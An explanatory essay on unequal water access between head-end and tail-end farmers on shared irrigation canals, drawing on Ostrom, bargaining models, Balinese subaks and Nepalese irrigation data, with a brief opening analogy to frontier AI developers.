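# Head-enders and tail-enders: unequal access to water in shared irrigation, and what it suggests about leaders and followers in AI

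## The head end, the tail end and the two problems of a shared canal

Irrigation brings water to crops on land where rain alone would give a poor harvest or none. Irrigated fields grow more than a third of the world's harvest, according to Mabry (1996), in *Canals and Communities*, a collection of anthropological studies. Much of their water still runs downhill from a river along an open canal, past one farm after another, which gives farmers unequal access to it. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner (1993), studies this inequality and uses the usual names for the two groups. Head-enders are close to the source and can take water before others, while tail-enders, at the far end, get what the others leave. Head-enders sometimes leave tail-enders without water and sometimes hold back, and a large body of field studies,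 theory and experiments examines why.

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models of their time, are loosely like head-enders. They reach new capabilities before the rivals, states and users who trail or depend on them. This is an analogy, since the irrigation studies are about farmers and water.

### From the river to the last field

A gravity-fed canal begins at the headworks, which divert river water into the main canal. The main canal carries the water along a gentle slope. In *Irrigation System*, a training text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the water next reaches division boxes, chambers with gates that split it among branch canals. Turnouts, which are openings in the canal bank, let some of the water into smaller channels, and field ditches carry it from the farm entrance to the crop. If the water in a ditch is too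 low to reach the field, the farmer raises it by placing a small barrier, called a check, across the ditch.

Slope and soil cause much of a canal's upkeep. Water in a steep canal runs fast, erodes the bed and banks, and drops the soil lower down, where the silt can block the channel. Builders therefore divide a steep descent into flatter sections with a drop between them. Earthen canals also lose water through the bed, and they need constant work to control weeds and damage from livestock and rodents. A lining of concrete, brick or stone reduces seepage and weeding, but it costs far more to build and takes skilled labor to repair.

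Seepage alone can put the tail at a disadvantage. Suppose a canal loses a tenth of its flow between each outlet and the next, and five farmers each take the whole flow for the same number of hours. The fifth farmer gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the water the first one gets, even though everyone has followed the rule.

### Upkeep and taking

Economists and political scientists class a canal as a common-pool resource. Schlager (2007), in *Community Management of Groundwater*, defines this as a resource that is hard to keep people out of and where whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Fisheries, forests and grazing land also fit this definition. On canals, the difficulty of keeping people out often starts with the planners, who have made some systems "long and lean" to bring at least a little water to as much land as possible. Some planners do this out of fairness, and others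 because serving more land makes the project's ratio of benefits to costs look better. Either way, some farmers end up short of water year after year.

Farmers on a canal have to solve two problems. The first is provision, or supplying the work and money to build and maintain the canal. The second is appropriation, or taking water from it.

Provision comes first, because nobody can irrigate until there is a diversion structure and a network of channels, and a single family can seldom pay for these. The works then need constant repair, which farmers may neglect. Suppose a day spent clearing silt from the headworks costs a farmer 10 in lost earnings, and the extra water is worth 4 to each of five farms. The group gains 20 for a cost of 10, but the farmer who does the work gets back only 4. Each farmer therefore does best if somebody else does it, and if all five wait, nobody clears the silt.

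The benefits of maintenance also depend on a farm's position along the canal. Work on the headworks helps everyone, but work on the last stretch helps only the last farm. A head-ender can let everything below his outlet fall apart and still irrigate, while a tail-ender needs the whole canal in order.

Appropriation on a canal also differs from overgrazing a shared pasture. A herder who grazes too many animals ruins grass that his own animals will need. A head-ender who leaves his gate open all night takes water only from the people below him, so he has much less reason of his own to stop.

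Schlager points out that farmers on surface canals can hardly solve one problem without the other. Before they agree to dig, they want some assurance about how much water they will get. Once the canal is running, they are more willing to help maintain it if the water rules work, and the rules work better when the canal is in good repair. The reverse can also happen, with theft leading to neglect and neglect to worse shortages. In *Institutional Design Principles for Accountability in Large Irrigation Systems*, Merrey reports a comparison of 47 irrigation systems by Tang, a scholar of public administration. All 21 systems with an adequate water supply rated well on both maintenance and obedience to the rules, but only 8 of the 26 with an inadequate supply did. These figures fit Schlager's account, but they cannot show which way the causes run, because rules are also easier to keep when there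 is plenty of water.

Farmers in the village of Tanrwan, on the Sone canal system in the Indian state of Bihar, worked on both problems. They repaired their channels twice a year and patrolled the upper reaches of their branch canal to stop illegal diversions. In *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, Tang and Ostrom retell the case from Nirmal Sengupta's work and stress that the farmers had arranged this before a government program came to organize them. Laboratory experiments have since included the same two decisions. In *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, subjects first choose how much to invest in shared infrastructure and then how much to extract from what it produces.

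### Position and wealth

In *Unequal Irrigators*, the economists Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson take seriously, and then qualify, the idea that the gap between head-enders and tail-enders is one more form of unequal wealth. Where land markets work well, buyers pay more for a plot near the source, so the price reflects the value of the better water. A farmer who bought a head-end plot last year has already paid for that advantage, and the windfall went to whoever owned the land when the canal opened.

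They give two reasons why that is incomplete. In many poor farming regions land markets work badly, so prices reflect only part of the difference. Even a perfect price would leave the order along the canal unchanged: "Head-end farmers, poor or not, get the water first." The price determines who has gained from the location, but the head-end owner can still decide each morning how much water goes on to the next farm. This is positional advantage, power that comes from acting before others in a sequence, regardless of wealth or skill.

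The distinction between wealth and position matters because wealth sometimes helps get the canal maintained. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a member with a large enough stake in a shared good may provide it even if he pays the whole cost himself. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson find a setting where this would hold in Pul Eliya, a village in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), where each landowner had to clean the canal that ran through his own land. If a holding twice the size contains twice the length of canal, the big owner gains in proportion from his own cleaning, and may do it even when his neighbors do nothing. Being first in line gives no comparable incentive, since a poor head-ender with half a hectare gets the first turn at the water but has only a small stake in the canal as a whole.

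Income inequality often occurs alongside the asymmetry between head and tail. Schlager, summarizing the large comparative studies that Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson reviewed, reports that both were associated with rule-breaking, poor maintenance and poor water delivery, but that nobody has identified the causal mechanism. The studies therefore support the claim that unequal canals do worse, but they don't show how much of the damage is due to position alone.

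### Measuring the gap

Researchers need numbers to compare canals. The engineering article *Performance Measures for Evaluation of Irrigation‐Water‐Delivery Systems* sets out four standards for water delivery: adequacy, efficiency, dependability and equity. Four simple measures cover most of what matters when comparing the head and tail of a canal.

The head-tail ratio is the water per hectare that reaches a farm (or group of farms) at the head, divided by the water per hectare that reaches one at the tail. Adequacy is the share of the crop's water need that the canal meets. Cropping intensity is the area that farmers plant over a year, counting each crop separately, as a percentage of the land they could irrigate, so a field with two crops a year has a cropping intensity of 200 percent. The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, measures inequality across all the farms,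 from 0 when everyone gets the same to nearly 1 when one user among many gets everything.

In a hypothetical example, a canal serves five farms of one hectare each. Each farm needs 100 units of water a season, and the canal delivers 400 units in total.

| Farm | Water needed | Water delivered | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (head) | 100 | 120 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 100% |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
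| 4 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 (tail) | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The head-tail ratio is 120/30, or 4. Average adequacy, with surplus water left out, is 74 percent. For the Gini coefficient the formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the water that farm $i$ gets, $n$ is the number of farms and $\bar{x}$ is the average delivery. The gaps between the first farm and the other four add up to 200. Those between the second farm and the three below it come to 160, those between the third and the last two to 100, and the gap between the fourth and the fifth is 20. That makes 480. The formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 960. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 80, or 4,000, and the Gini coefficient is 0.24.

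If the five farms shared equally, each would get 80 units, the ratio would fall to 1 and the Gini to 0. Average adequacy would rise only from 74 to 80 percent, because the canal is short of water. The gain comes from the 30 units that farms 1 and 2 took beyond their crops' needs. Those units did little for them but would have doubled the last farm's supply.

The Gini takes no account of where a farm lies, so it would still be 0.24 if the deliveries were reversed and the tail got 120 and the head 30. The ratio does reflect location, but it leaves out the middle of the canal. Neither measure separates seepage from theft or from a bad timetable. Engineers partly solve this by comparing scheduled water with crop needs, and then delivered water with scheduled water. The first comparison shows whether the schedule allotted a tail-ender too little, and the second shows whether he received less than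 his allotment, for example because his neighbors took some of it.

Measurements do not always show that tail-enders get less water. *Equity in a tertiary canal of the Indus Basin Irrigation System (IBIS)* reports that the water allowance on one small canal in Pakistan's Punjab did not vary significantly with distance from the head. The result covers only that canal, and the estimates of flow depended on the method of calculation.

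### The case for central command

If each farmer gains when others do the work, and the first in line can take all the water, it seems natural to conclude that somebody must be in charge. The historian Wittfogel (1957) made a sweeping version of this argument in *Oriental Despotism*, mainly about provision. Water is heavy and gathers in bulk, so before modern machines only mass labor could control a large river. Somebody had to direct that labor by keeping registers of workers, setting quotas, calling people up, marching them to the site, and supplying them with food and materials. In nineteenth-century Egypt, the whole population liable for forced labor worked in four shifts of 45 days each on the waterworks of the ruler Mehmed Ali. Wittfogel argued that those who control such an organization are well placed to control everything else, and he traced the despotic states of Egypt, Mesopotamia,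 China and elsewhere to this cause.

Wittfogel made an exception, often left out of summaries, for small-scale farming in which a single family or a small group of neighbors could dig, dam and share out water without any far-reaching organization. He called this hydroagriculture. A well-run village canal therefore does not refute him, but it does count against a looser belief that spread among development planners, who, Mabry writes, typically assumed that centralized management was more efficient. The theory of the commons encouraged a similar belief. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that users will always ruin a resource that is open to all unless it becomes privately owned or regulated by the government. Ostrom and Gardner describe the resulting presumption that users cannot make rules for themselves, so an outside authority should take over.

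The anthropologist Robert Hunt made a more careful version of this claim in 1988. Mabry reports that Hunt compared fifteen systems of between 700 and 30,000 hectares and found no fixed relationship between size and the structure of authority. A research award listed in the grants database Grantome cites earlier work with the same result over a wider range, from 700 to 458,000 hectares. Hunt did expect that any system above about 100 hectares would very probably have a "unified administrative authority structure", meaning a single management, but this leaves open whom the managers answer to. In another comparison of fifty cases cited by Mabry, systems of 40 to 400 hectares usually had a central official, either elected by the irrigators or appointed by the state. Mabry suspects that hectares may be the wrong variable. The number of irrigators who must agree may be what strains a canal's management,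 since groups that work by consensus average about six members and seldom exceed fifteen.

So a big canal probably needs a manager, but it is much less clear that the manager has to be a government department. Merrey, who wrote for the International Irrigation Management Institute, distinguishes agency-managed systems, run by a government department, from farmer-managed systems, whose users make and enforce the rules. The farmer-managed ones tend to be smaller, but he notes very large ones in Nepal, Argentina and the United States.

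Many are also very old. On Bali, local irrigation communities called subaks have coordinated the flooding of their rice terraces through a network of water temples for about a thousand years. Wittfogel listed the subaks among his examples of compulsory labor. Irrigation communities more than five centuries old still operate on the Mediterranean coast of Spain, and small canals in the Nepalese foothills are up to four hundred years old. Mabry also cites a 1992 World Bank estimate that 85 percent of the world's irrigated cropland relied on small gravity canals run by local farmers' groups, some of them independent and others at the lower end of larger systems.

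These cases show that farmers can govern a canal for a very long time without central command. They are weaker evidence of how often farmers succeed, because canals that failed in their first decades left few records. A canal's age also doesn't prove that it is fair, since it can run for four hundred years while the last farms go short of water every dry season. Ostrom and Gardner took up the separate question of what a head-ender stands to gain by leaving water in the canal, and treated it as a bargain between head-enders and tail-enders over who does the upkeep.

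## Why upstream farmers may need downstream farmers

Head-enders may not be able to keep the canal open by themselves, so tail-enders can trade their labor for water. Ostrom and Gardner study this bargain, which can leave both sides better off. In a dry season head-enders would rather keep the water, but tail-enders who get none can refuse to work on the canal. Anderies calls these "interdependent incentives" in *Environmental variability and collective action* and argues that they may produce cooperation under favorable conditions.

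### Trading labor for water

This invented example of the trade treats the head-enders as one party and the tail-enders as another. Before the season, each side decides whether to work on the canal, and its net gain is the value of its crops minus the cost of its work. If both sides work, they net 80 in total. If only the head-enders work, they clear enough of the channel to water their own fields and net 30. The best the tail-enders can do on their own is net 0 by not working, because any water they brought into the canal would pass the head-enders' gates first.

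The pair 30 and 0 is the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if bargaining fails. Working together yields 50 more than that. If the two sides split the 50 equally, the head-enders end up with 55 and the tail-enders with 25. In symbols, let $V$ be the canal's total when both sides work, and let $d_h$ and $d_t$ be what the head-enders and the tail-enders get without a deal. Their payoffs from the bargain are then

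$$h = d_h + \frac{V - d_h - d_t}{2}, \qquad t = d_t + \frac{V - d_h - d_t}{2}$$

The equal split is an assumption that suits two parties who bargain equally well. The mathematician John Nash derived it in 1950 from a short list of conditions he thought a reasonable bargain should meet. Real farmers could settle anywhere from 30 for the head-enders and 50 for the tail-enders to 80 for the head-enders and nothing for the tail-enders. Outside that range, one side would do better alone.

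The tail-enders receive their 25 as water. Suppose the crops are worth 100 and upkeep takes labor worth 20, of which the tail-enders do 15. To come out 25 ahead, they need enough water to grow crops worth 40. If they did all the upkeep, they would need enough for crops worth 45. The water a head-ender leaves in the canal in effect compensates the tail-enders for their labor, so he should expect to leave more when they do more of the upkeep.

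### How a better canal can hurt the tail

Now suppose a donor replaces the old headworks, which the farmers had to keep rebuilding, with permanent ones. These bring in more water and need much less labor, so the canal's total rises, but what the head-enders can get on their own rises even more.

| Invented example | Old headworks | Permanent headworks |
|---|---|---|
| Canal's total if both sides work | 80 | 100 |
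| Head-enders on their own | 30 | 70 |
| Tail-enders on their own | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from working together | 50 | 30 |
| Head-enders' payoff from the bargain | 55 | 85 |
| Tail-enders' payoff from the bargain | 25 | 15 |

The farmers together are 20 better off, but the tail-enders are 10 worse off. They lose because the head-enders need them less, even though nobody has stolen water or broken a promise. Since $d_t$ is 0, the tail-enders get half of $V - d_h$, which falls whenever a project adds more to the head-enders' solo return than to the joint total. They would still lose from this project if they got a third or a tenth of $V - d_h$, as long as the fraction stayed the same.

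Ostrom (1993), in *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action*, treats the rules that farmers make for their canal as a form of capital. She argues that planners who ignore how new works affect those rules may find the works less productive than they intended, and she uses this to explain why many improvements funded by foreign donors have been counterproductive. The example shows one way this could happen. The canal nets 100 only if the tail-enders keep working. If they stay away because they think 15 is too little or find the new terms insulting, the canal nets 70, less than before the donor arrived. Field data on Nepalese canals with and without permanent headworks can be used to check the general idea.

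The head-enders gain 30 from the project, so they could make up the tail-enders' loss of 10 with a side payment, meaning money or another benefit in return for restraint (here, not opposing the project). But once the headworks are in place, the head-enders have no reason to pay. If the two sides negotiated before construction and treated the old bargain of 55 and 25 as the fallback, an equal split of the extra 20 would give 65 and 35. To get this deal, the tail-enders would need some way to block the project, and the head-enders would have to keep their promise after the builders left.

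The donor could instead spend the money on lining the canal below the head-enders' gates, which might raise the joint total to 100 and leave the head-enders' solo return at 30. The formula would again give the head-enders 65 and the tail-enders 35. This would take no advance promise, because the head-enders would still need the tail-enders' help with the headworks.

### Where the bargain can fail

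The example assumes that the head-enders need the labor, that the tail-enders would really withhold it, that the tail-enders can act as a single party, and that somebody can make both sides keep the deal. Each assumption can fail on a real canal.

Some upstream users do not need anybody's help. *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users*, by Schlager and Blomquist, gives the example of a Colorado farmer with a senior water right, which state law protects against holders of later rights. He may refuse to cooperate with his neighbors because he will get his water anyway. The law gives him a strong disagreement point, as location does for a head-ender.

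Technology can also reduce the need for labor. Meinzen-Dick reports on a phone survey of 336 leaders of water users' associations in Nepal, along with case studies of ten irrigation systems, at a time when many Nepalese men were leaving to work elsewhere. The associations had begun to collect money for maintenance, and machines had taken over some of the men's work. The switch to cash need not end the bargain, since tail-enders can withhold money as well as labor. Machines are a bigger threat to it if they let the head-enders maintain the canal cheaply by themselves. (Wells and wage work change the other side of the bargain, by raising what tail-enders can get without the canal.)

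Even when the head-enders need the labor, they may doubt that the tail-enders would withhold it. Suppose they offer the tail-enders 5 instead of 25, take it or leave it. In a single season the tail-enders do better to accept, since refusing gets them nothing. Over many seasons a strike makes more sense. The tail-enders lose 5 a year, while the head-enders lose 45, the difference between the 75 they hoped for and the 30 they can get alone. The smaller the offer, the less the tail-enders lose by refusing it. With the permanent headworks, the head-enders would lose only 25 a year from the same strike, because they could get 70 alone.

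These sums leave out hunger. A family that eats its own rice may not be able to give up even a poor harvest, and head-enders who know this can wait for the family to give in. The threat also depends on how often the canal needs work. Tail-enders have leverage every year if farmers have to clear silt each spring, but very little between repairs if a structure needs fixing only once in twenty years.

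The tail-enders also have to agree among themselves. A strike by one household out of twenty hardly matters, and each household would prefer that the others did the striking. The head-enders can exploit this by offering a little extra water to the few who come to work. Farmers in the middle of the canal, who are downstream of some farms and upstream of others, may side with the head-enders in a dispute about water for the last fields. *Inequality of access in irrigation systems of the Mid-Hills of Nepal* describes tail-end farmers as having high transaction costs when they negotiate for water, meaning that a deal takes a lot of time and trouble to reach. If it takes too much, the tail-enders may never make their demand, however much the head-enders need them.

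Enforcement matters because the tail-enders do their work before the season, so the head-enders can accept the labor and then keep the water. Suppose that, with the canal clean, taking everything would bring the head-enders 65 instead of the agreed 55, and that the tail-enders would respond by never working on the canal again. The head-enders would gain 10 once ($g$) and lose 25 in every later year ($L$). They do better to keep their word if they value income next year at more than $g/(g+L)$ of the same income this year, which here is about 29 percent. That is a low threshold for farmers who expect to stay on the land. With the permanent headworks, cheating costs them only 15 a year, so the threshold for the same gain of 10 rises to 40 percent. A drought also raises the threshold, because water is worth more. If taking everything in a dry year gained them 30, the threshold on the old canal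 would be 55 percent.

All this assumes that the tail-enders can tell when the head-enders have cheated. A dry gate at the tail may mean theft or just a low river. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, summarizes a game she built with Weissing in which some farmers may steal water and others may watch for thieves. The game has several equilibria, and in some of them monitoring is useless or does harm. Monitoring limits stealing only if a monitor earns enough from catching a thief to cover the cost of looking. If a night on patrol costs a farmer 3 and one patrol in four catches somebody, each catch has to be worth at least 12 to him. A farmer who gets only his neighbors' gratitude for a catch may soon stop patrolling.

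Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) write that arrangements users organize themselves may prove fragile or short-lived, because they rely on continued bargaining and voluntary compliance. Alternatively, an outside institution can set and enforce the allocation rules, and they cite evidence that farmers may adjust to such rules even if they had no part in designing them. An outside authority can make a deal binding, but if it also takes over the maintenance, head-enders no longer have a reason to make one.

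### Pests on the Balinese terraces

An upstream farmer may need his downstream neighbors for pest control as well as labor. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, describe how this works on Bali, where the subaks share water among rice terraces. Rats, insects and plant diseases spread from field to field and need standing rice to live on. If neighbors harvest at the same time and leave a large enough area fallow, the pests lose their habitat and their numbers collapse. In field data, pest losses are around 1 percent when farmers synchronize their harvests and more than 50 percent when they crop continually. But fields need the most water at planting, when the soil is dry, so farmers who plant together all need the water at once.

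Lansing and Miller reduce this to a game between two farmers, similar in spirit to the model of Nepalese canals in Ostrom's *Incentives, rules of the game, and development* (1996). Each farmer plants on one of two dates, A or B. There is enough water for one farmer at a time, and the upstream farmer has first claim on it. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets a full harvest, counted as 1, and the downstream farmer loses a fraction δ of his to drought. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water, but each loses a fraction ρ of his harvest to pests. In each cell below, the upstream farmer's harvest comes first.

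| | Downstream farmer plants on A | Downstream farmer plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream farmer plants on A** | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| **Upstream farmer plants on B** | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The upstream farmer always wants to plant on the same date as his neighbor. The downstream farmer wants this only if he would lose no more to drought than to pests (δ ≤ ρ). In that case they only have to agree on a date, and someone has to announce it. Lansing and Miller think the water temples do this. At one weir on the Petanu river, representatives of ten subaks meet in a temple once a year to choose the cropping pattern. The temple needs no power to punish anyone, since no farmer gains by ignoring the date.

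If δ is larger than ρ, the upstream farmer wants both to plant on the same date and the downstream farmer wants them to plant on different dates, so no choice of dates suits both. The only equilibrium is for each to choose between the two dates at random, with equal odds. With invented values of 0.4 for δ and 0.3 for ρ, the upstream farmer can then expect 0.85 and the downstream farmer 0.65, for a total of 1.5. Planting on the same date would yield a total of 1.6, but the downstream farmer would get only 0.6 of it, and he can get 0.7 by choosing the other date.

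In this case, the upstream farmer gains by sharing water. Suppose he passes on enough to reduce his own harvest by 0.12 and raise his neighbor's by the same amount. If they plant together, he gets 0.88 and his neighbor gets 0.72, so both do better than with the coin tosses, and the downstream farmer has no reason to switch dates. Lansing and Miller find that some such arrangement exists whenever the pest loss ρ is between half of δ and δ, and that the upstream farmer has to share more equally as ρ gets closer to half of δ. If ρ is less than half of δ, planting together produces a smaller total harvest than the coin tosses do, so there is no gain to divide.

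The downstream farmer therefore has leverage only when drought would hurt him more than pests, because only then would he really plant on the other date. Staggering the crops would be in his own interest, so he would not have to organize a strike. If pests would hurt him more, he would plant at the same time as the upstream farmer even if the upstream farmer kept all the water. So a shared fear of pests can explain why Balinese farmers plant together, but in this model it explains water sharing only in the middle range.

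Lansing and Miller also point out that more pests can increase the total harvest. In the example, if ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.45, the downstream farmer would stop staggering his planting and plant at the same time as the upstream farmer. The total harvest would rise from 1.5 to 1.6, but the downstream farmer's would fall from 0.65 to 0.6, so he would be worse off, as he is with the permanent headworks.

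### How well the pest model fits Bali

Dramatic evidence comes from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties from the 1960s on. The Balinese government required farmers to plant the new rice two or three times a year, and by 1977 it covered 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. Farmers abandoned the temple schedules, and district offices soon reported chaos in the water supply and explosions of pests. A variety that resisted an insect called the brown planthopper proved vulnerable to tungro virus, and its replacement proved vulnerable to another disease. Between 1982 and 1985 output dropped sharply, and in some areas pests destroyed nearly the whole crop. Farmers pressed for a return to coordinated planting, and the government came to support the temples' role in pest control.

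This episode changed several things at once, although Lansing and Miller call it a natural experiment. They note that the new varieties tend to be much more susceptible to pests, so some of the losses may have come from the seed rather than the broken schedule. The episode is good evidence that synchronized planting matters on Bali, but it doesn't test whether upstream farmers gave up water to get it.

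In a 1998 survey that comes closer to the farmers' motives, they asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pest damage or water shortages were worse. Almost all farmers in the middle and lower parts of each subak were more concerned about water, while those at the top were about equally concerned about both. The contrast was sharper among six subaks that formed pairs in which one got most of its water from the other. Upstream farmers there worried mainly about pests and downstream farmers about water, as the model predicts. The survey measured concerns rather than behavior, but videotapes of monthly meetings between the heads of subaks provide some evidence of behavior. Upstream heads were more willing to synchronize when pests threatened, and planting was more fragmented in years of light rain, when δ would have been high.

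A computer simulation by Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer extends the idea to 172 subaks on two rivers. Each simulated subak compares its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbors every year and copies the best cropping pattern. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settle into a pattern close to the real one. When pest damage is set low, only scattered neighbors coordinate, but at realistic levels large blocks along the tributaries plant together. The simulation's predicted yields for two harvests in 1989 correlated with the actual yields at about 0.9. This suggests that the logic also holds with more than two farmers. However, the simulated subaks copy each other and never negotiate, so the result supports the argument about planting together but has little bearing on deals over water.

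The simplest objection to the two-farmer game is that neighbors can usually see what is growing in the next field, so they are unlikely to choose their planting dates blindly, as the coin toss assumes. Lansing and Miller acknowledge that if one farmer moved first, the outcome could depend on which one. In the example above, suppose the upstream farmer plants first. His neighbor sees this and chooses the other date, and both get 0.7. The upstream farmer would give up as much as 0.3 of his harvest to avoid that outcome. If the downstream farmer has to plant first, the upstream farmer copies him and gets a full harvest without sharing anything. How much the upstream farmer needs to share therefore depends on the planting order, which the game leaves out.

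The random choice also affects whether a deal needs enforcement. When ρ is more than two thirds of δ, the upstream farmer can offer enough water to keep his neighbor on the same date without enforcement, and still do better than with the coin tosses. Between half and two thirds, giving up that much water would leave him worse off than the coin tosses. A smaller amount could still benefit both farmers, but the downstream farmer would then be tempted to switch dates after agreeing, so somebody would have to enforce the deal, and a temple that only announces dates would not be enough.

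Each "farmer" in the game stands for a whole subak of many households, much as the labor bargain treats the tail-enders as one party. Lansing and Miller justify this by noting that members of a subak live close together, marry into each other's families and can easily see who is cheating. Subaks also have written rules and punish members who break them, and the Balinese say that "the voice of the subak is the voice of God." Harvests are also similar within a subak. In a survey of forty farmers, 97 percent thought their own harvest was about the same as others' in their subak, and yields on test plots were typically within 5 percent of each other. But an upstream group would have to give up water to a downstream one in a different subak, where family ties and everyday contact are mostly missing and farmers' guesses about each other's harvests vary much more.

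## Evidence from irrigation systems in Nepal

If head-enders leave water in the canal because they need the tail-enders' labor, tail-enders should do best on canals that need a lot of work to stay open. Nepal is a good place to check this because its canals differ in how much work they need. Farmer-managed systems serve about three quarters of the country's irrigated land, according to Regmi's *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*. Many of these systems have simple headworks that the farmers repeatedly rebuild, while the government and foreign donors have built modern canals elsewhere in the country.

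### From case studies to a database

Most of the evidence comes from the Nepal Irrigation Institutions and Systems database. It grew out of a 1989 assignment from the United States Agency for International Development, which sent Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues to evaluate Nepal's decentralization program. Ostrom recalls in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that the program was highly centralized and that the team saw little use in merely criticizing it. They proposed instead to study why farmer-run canals seemed to work so much better than government-run ones.

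The team began with 135 case studies it had gathered in Nepal and from published work. To code a case, a researcher reads it and answers a fixed list of questions about the canal, such as what kind of headworks it has, what condition it is in and whether the last farms get enough water. The answers let researchers compare canals that different people described for different purposes. Shivakoti and Ostrom (1993) discuss how to build a structured database from qualitative cases in this way. The method leaves gaps because an author interested in construction, for example, may not have recorded who went short of water in spring.

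The Ford Foundation then paid for field visits. John Ambler of the foundation worried that farmer-managed canals might look better only because they were smaller. He encouraged the researchers to add some larger farmer-managed systems and some smaller agency-managed ones, to compare medium-sized canals of both kinds. They visited 80 systems, filled in missing answers and checked the old ones. Ostrom reports that the earlier coding was quite accurate and that the added canals strengthened the earlier findings. Later additions, many of them by researchers at an agricultural institute in Chitwan, in the southern lowlands, brought the database to 231 systems, 183 managed by farmers and 48 by the government.

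### How much water reaches the tail

Adequate and predictable water could reach the tail in 53 percent of the farmer-managed systems, compared with 11 percent of the agency-managed ones. If the researchers had an answer for every system, that is about 97 farmer-managed systems and only about five agency-managed ones. Five more successes would raise the agency share to about 21 percent, so a few mistaken judgments could change that figure considerably but could not explain the gap.

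Almost half of the farmer-managed canals did not meet this standard either. Ostrom warns against being smug about them, since some have failed completely and others have broken down after running well for a long time.

Ostrom reports the same ranking on three other measures. Farmer-managed systems were in better physical condition, given the type of works they had, carried a larger share of their water from head to tail (which she calls technical efficiency), and had higher cropping intensity. Rivers are full in the monsoon and low in winter and spring, so a tail-ender's supply in the dry months is a harder test of how well farmers share. Regmi notes that Ostrom and Gardner had earlier found abundant water at the tail in winter and spring about three times as often in farmer-managed systems.

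The political scientist Wai Fung Lam made the most systematic comparison in his 1998 book, *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal*. He used several variables to build an index for each of three outcomes: agricultural productivity, physical condition and water delivery, which covers whether water is adequate, reliable and fairly shared. According to Regmi's summary, farmer-managed systems did better on all three by statistically significant margins. Rule-following was high in more than half of the farmer-managed systems, compared with a fifth of the agency-managed ones. Violations were minor in nine out of ten farmer-managed systems and five out of ten agency-managed ones. Farmers in the farmer-managed systems also trusted each other nearly twice as much.

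Comparing averages could mislead if, for example, the government had taken on all the steep sites. Regression analysis deals with this by estimating the gap between farmer-managed and government-managed canals that are otherwise alike. Ostrom says farmer-managed systems still did better when the analysis controlled for size, slope and other relevant physical characteristics.

Government canals do badly despite having more money and better engineers. *Improving the performance of small-scale irrigation systems* (Lam 1996) points to incentives, explaining that farmers on agency-managed systems usually have little reason to take part in running them and that their inaction often leads to poor performance. Officials' incentives are not much better. Regmi describes them as short of money and staff, with little to gain from long-term working relationships with farmers. Many write one simple rule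 for everybody and then neglect to enforce it. When the rule does not suit a farmer's crops, he may cut into the canal bank and take the water he needs.

### Worse with new headworks, better with lined canals

In the database, systems without permanent headworks also performed better than those with modern ones of cement and steel, yet systems with fully lined canals performed well. The difference is puzzling because both are modern engineering, and donors had long assumed that both would help. *An Institutional Analysis of the Effects of Different Modes of Assistance* (1998) describes this as the accepted view among policy makers, who wanted to finance permanent diversion structures and the lining of key stretches of canals that farmers already ran.

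Ostrom explains the difference by how much head-enders need tail-enders' labor. On most farmer-managed systems, she writes, head-enders do not have enough labor to maintain the canal year after year, so tail-enders have real bargaining power. Permanent headworks reduce the labor needed, so tail-enders lose that power, and fewer of them get water in the dry seasons. Lining the canal also saves labor, but it lets more water reach the tail, which apparently outweighs any bargaining power the tail-enders lose.

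Ostrom's account contains two mechanisms: leverage, as in the bargaining model, and conversation. Farmers who have to rebuild a dam every spring have to meet and talk about who will work and who will get water, and a permanent structure removes the need for that meeting. The two mechanisms call for different remedies. If leverage matters, money could replace labor, but Ostrom notes that farmers on government systems do not pay water fees consistently, and that the fees are not spent on the canal where they were collected. If conversation matters, an annual meeting might help even on a canal that needs hardly any work. Comparing systems with and without permanent headworks cannot separate the two mechanisms, because farmers with permanent headworks lose both at once.

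The effects of headworks are also hard to separate from those of management, because most agency-managed systems have modern gates. *Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal*, which draws on four years of research, reports that farmer-led systems, especially those without modern engineering, outperform government-run ones. This suggests that the pattern also holds among farmer-run canals.

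A further explanation is that the builders ignored existing arrangements for sharing water. Ostrom writes that on many agency-managed systems nobody clarified the existing water rights before construction, and the government or donor assumed that farmers would work out the distribution afterwards. Regmi retells a case from the Chiregad project in Dang, in western Nepal, where five farmer-managed systems had supplied adequate water to five villages. The project replaced them with one system that had permanent headworks and cement-lined canals. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the old systems' water managers, and afterwards only three of the villages received water consistently.

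Chiregad received lined canals, which are associated with good performance elsewhere, but two villages still ended up worse off. Lining may help tail-enders only if someone is still responsible for sending water to them. One case cannot settle this, especially since the project changed the headworks, lining and management at the same time. Ostrom does not think the harm is inevitable, and argues that planners could reverse the relationship if they built on farmers' existing arrangements.

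### Does farmer management cause the difference?

Nobody assigned canals to farmers or to the government at random, so the gap between them could come from something else.

The database may not be representative, because it began with case studies and researchers tend to write about canals that interest them. Meinzen-Dick, Pradhan and Zhang (2022), in *Migration and Gender Dynamics of Irrigation Governance in Nepal*, mention that researchers have repeatedly studied several well-known canals, such as Argali and Chhatis Mauja. Farmers' canals that failed leave few records, whereas government canals that work badly stay in the department's records.

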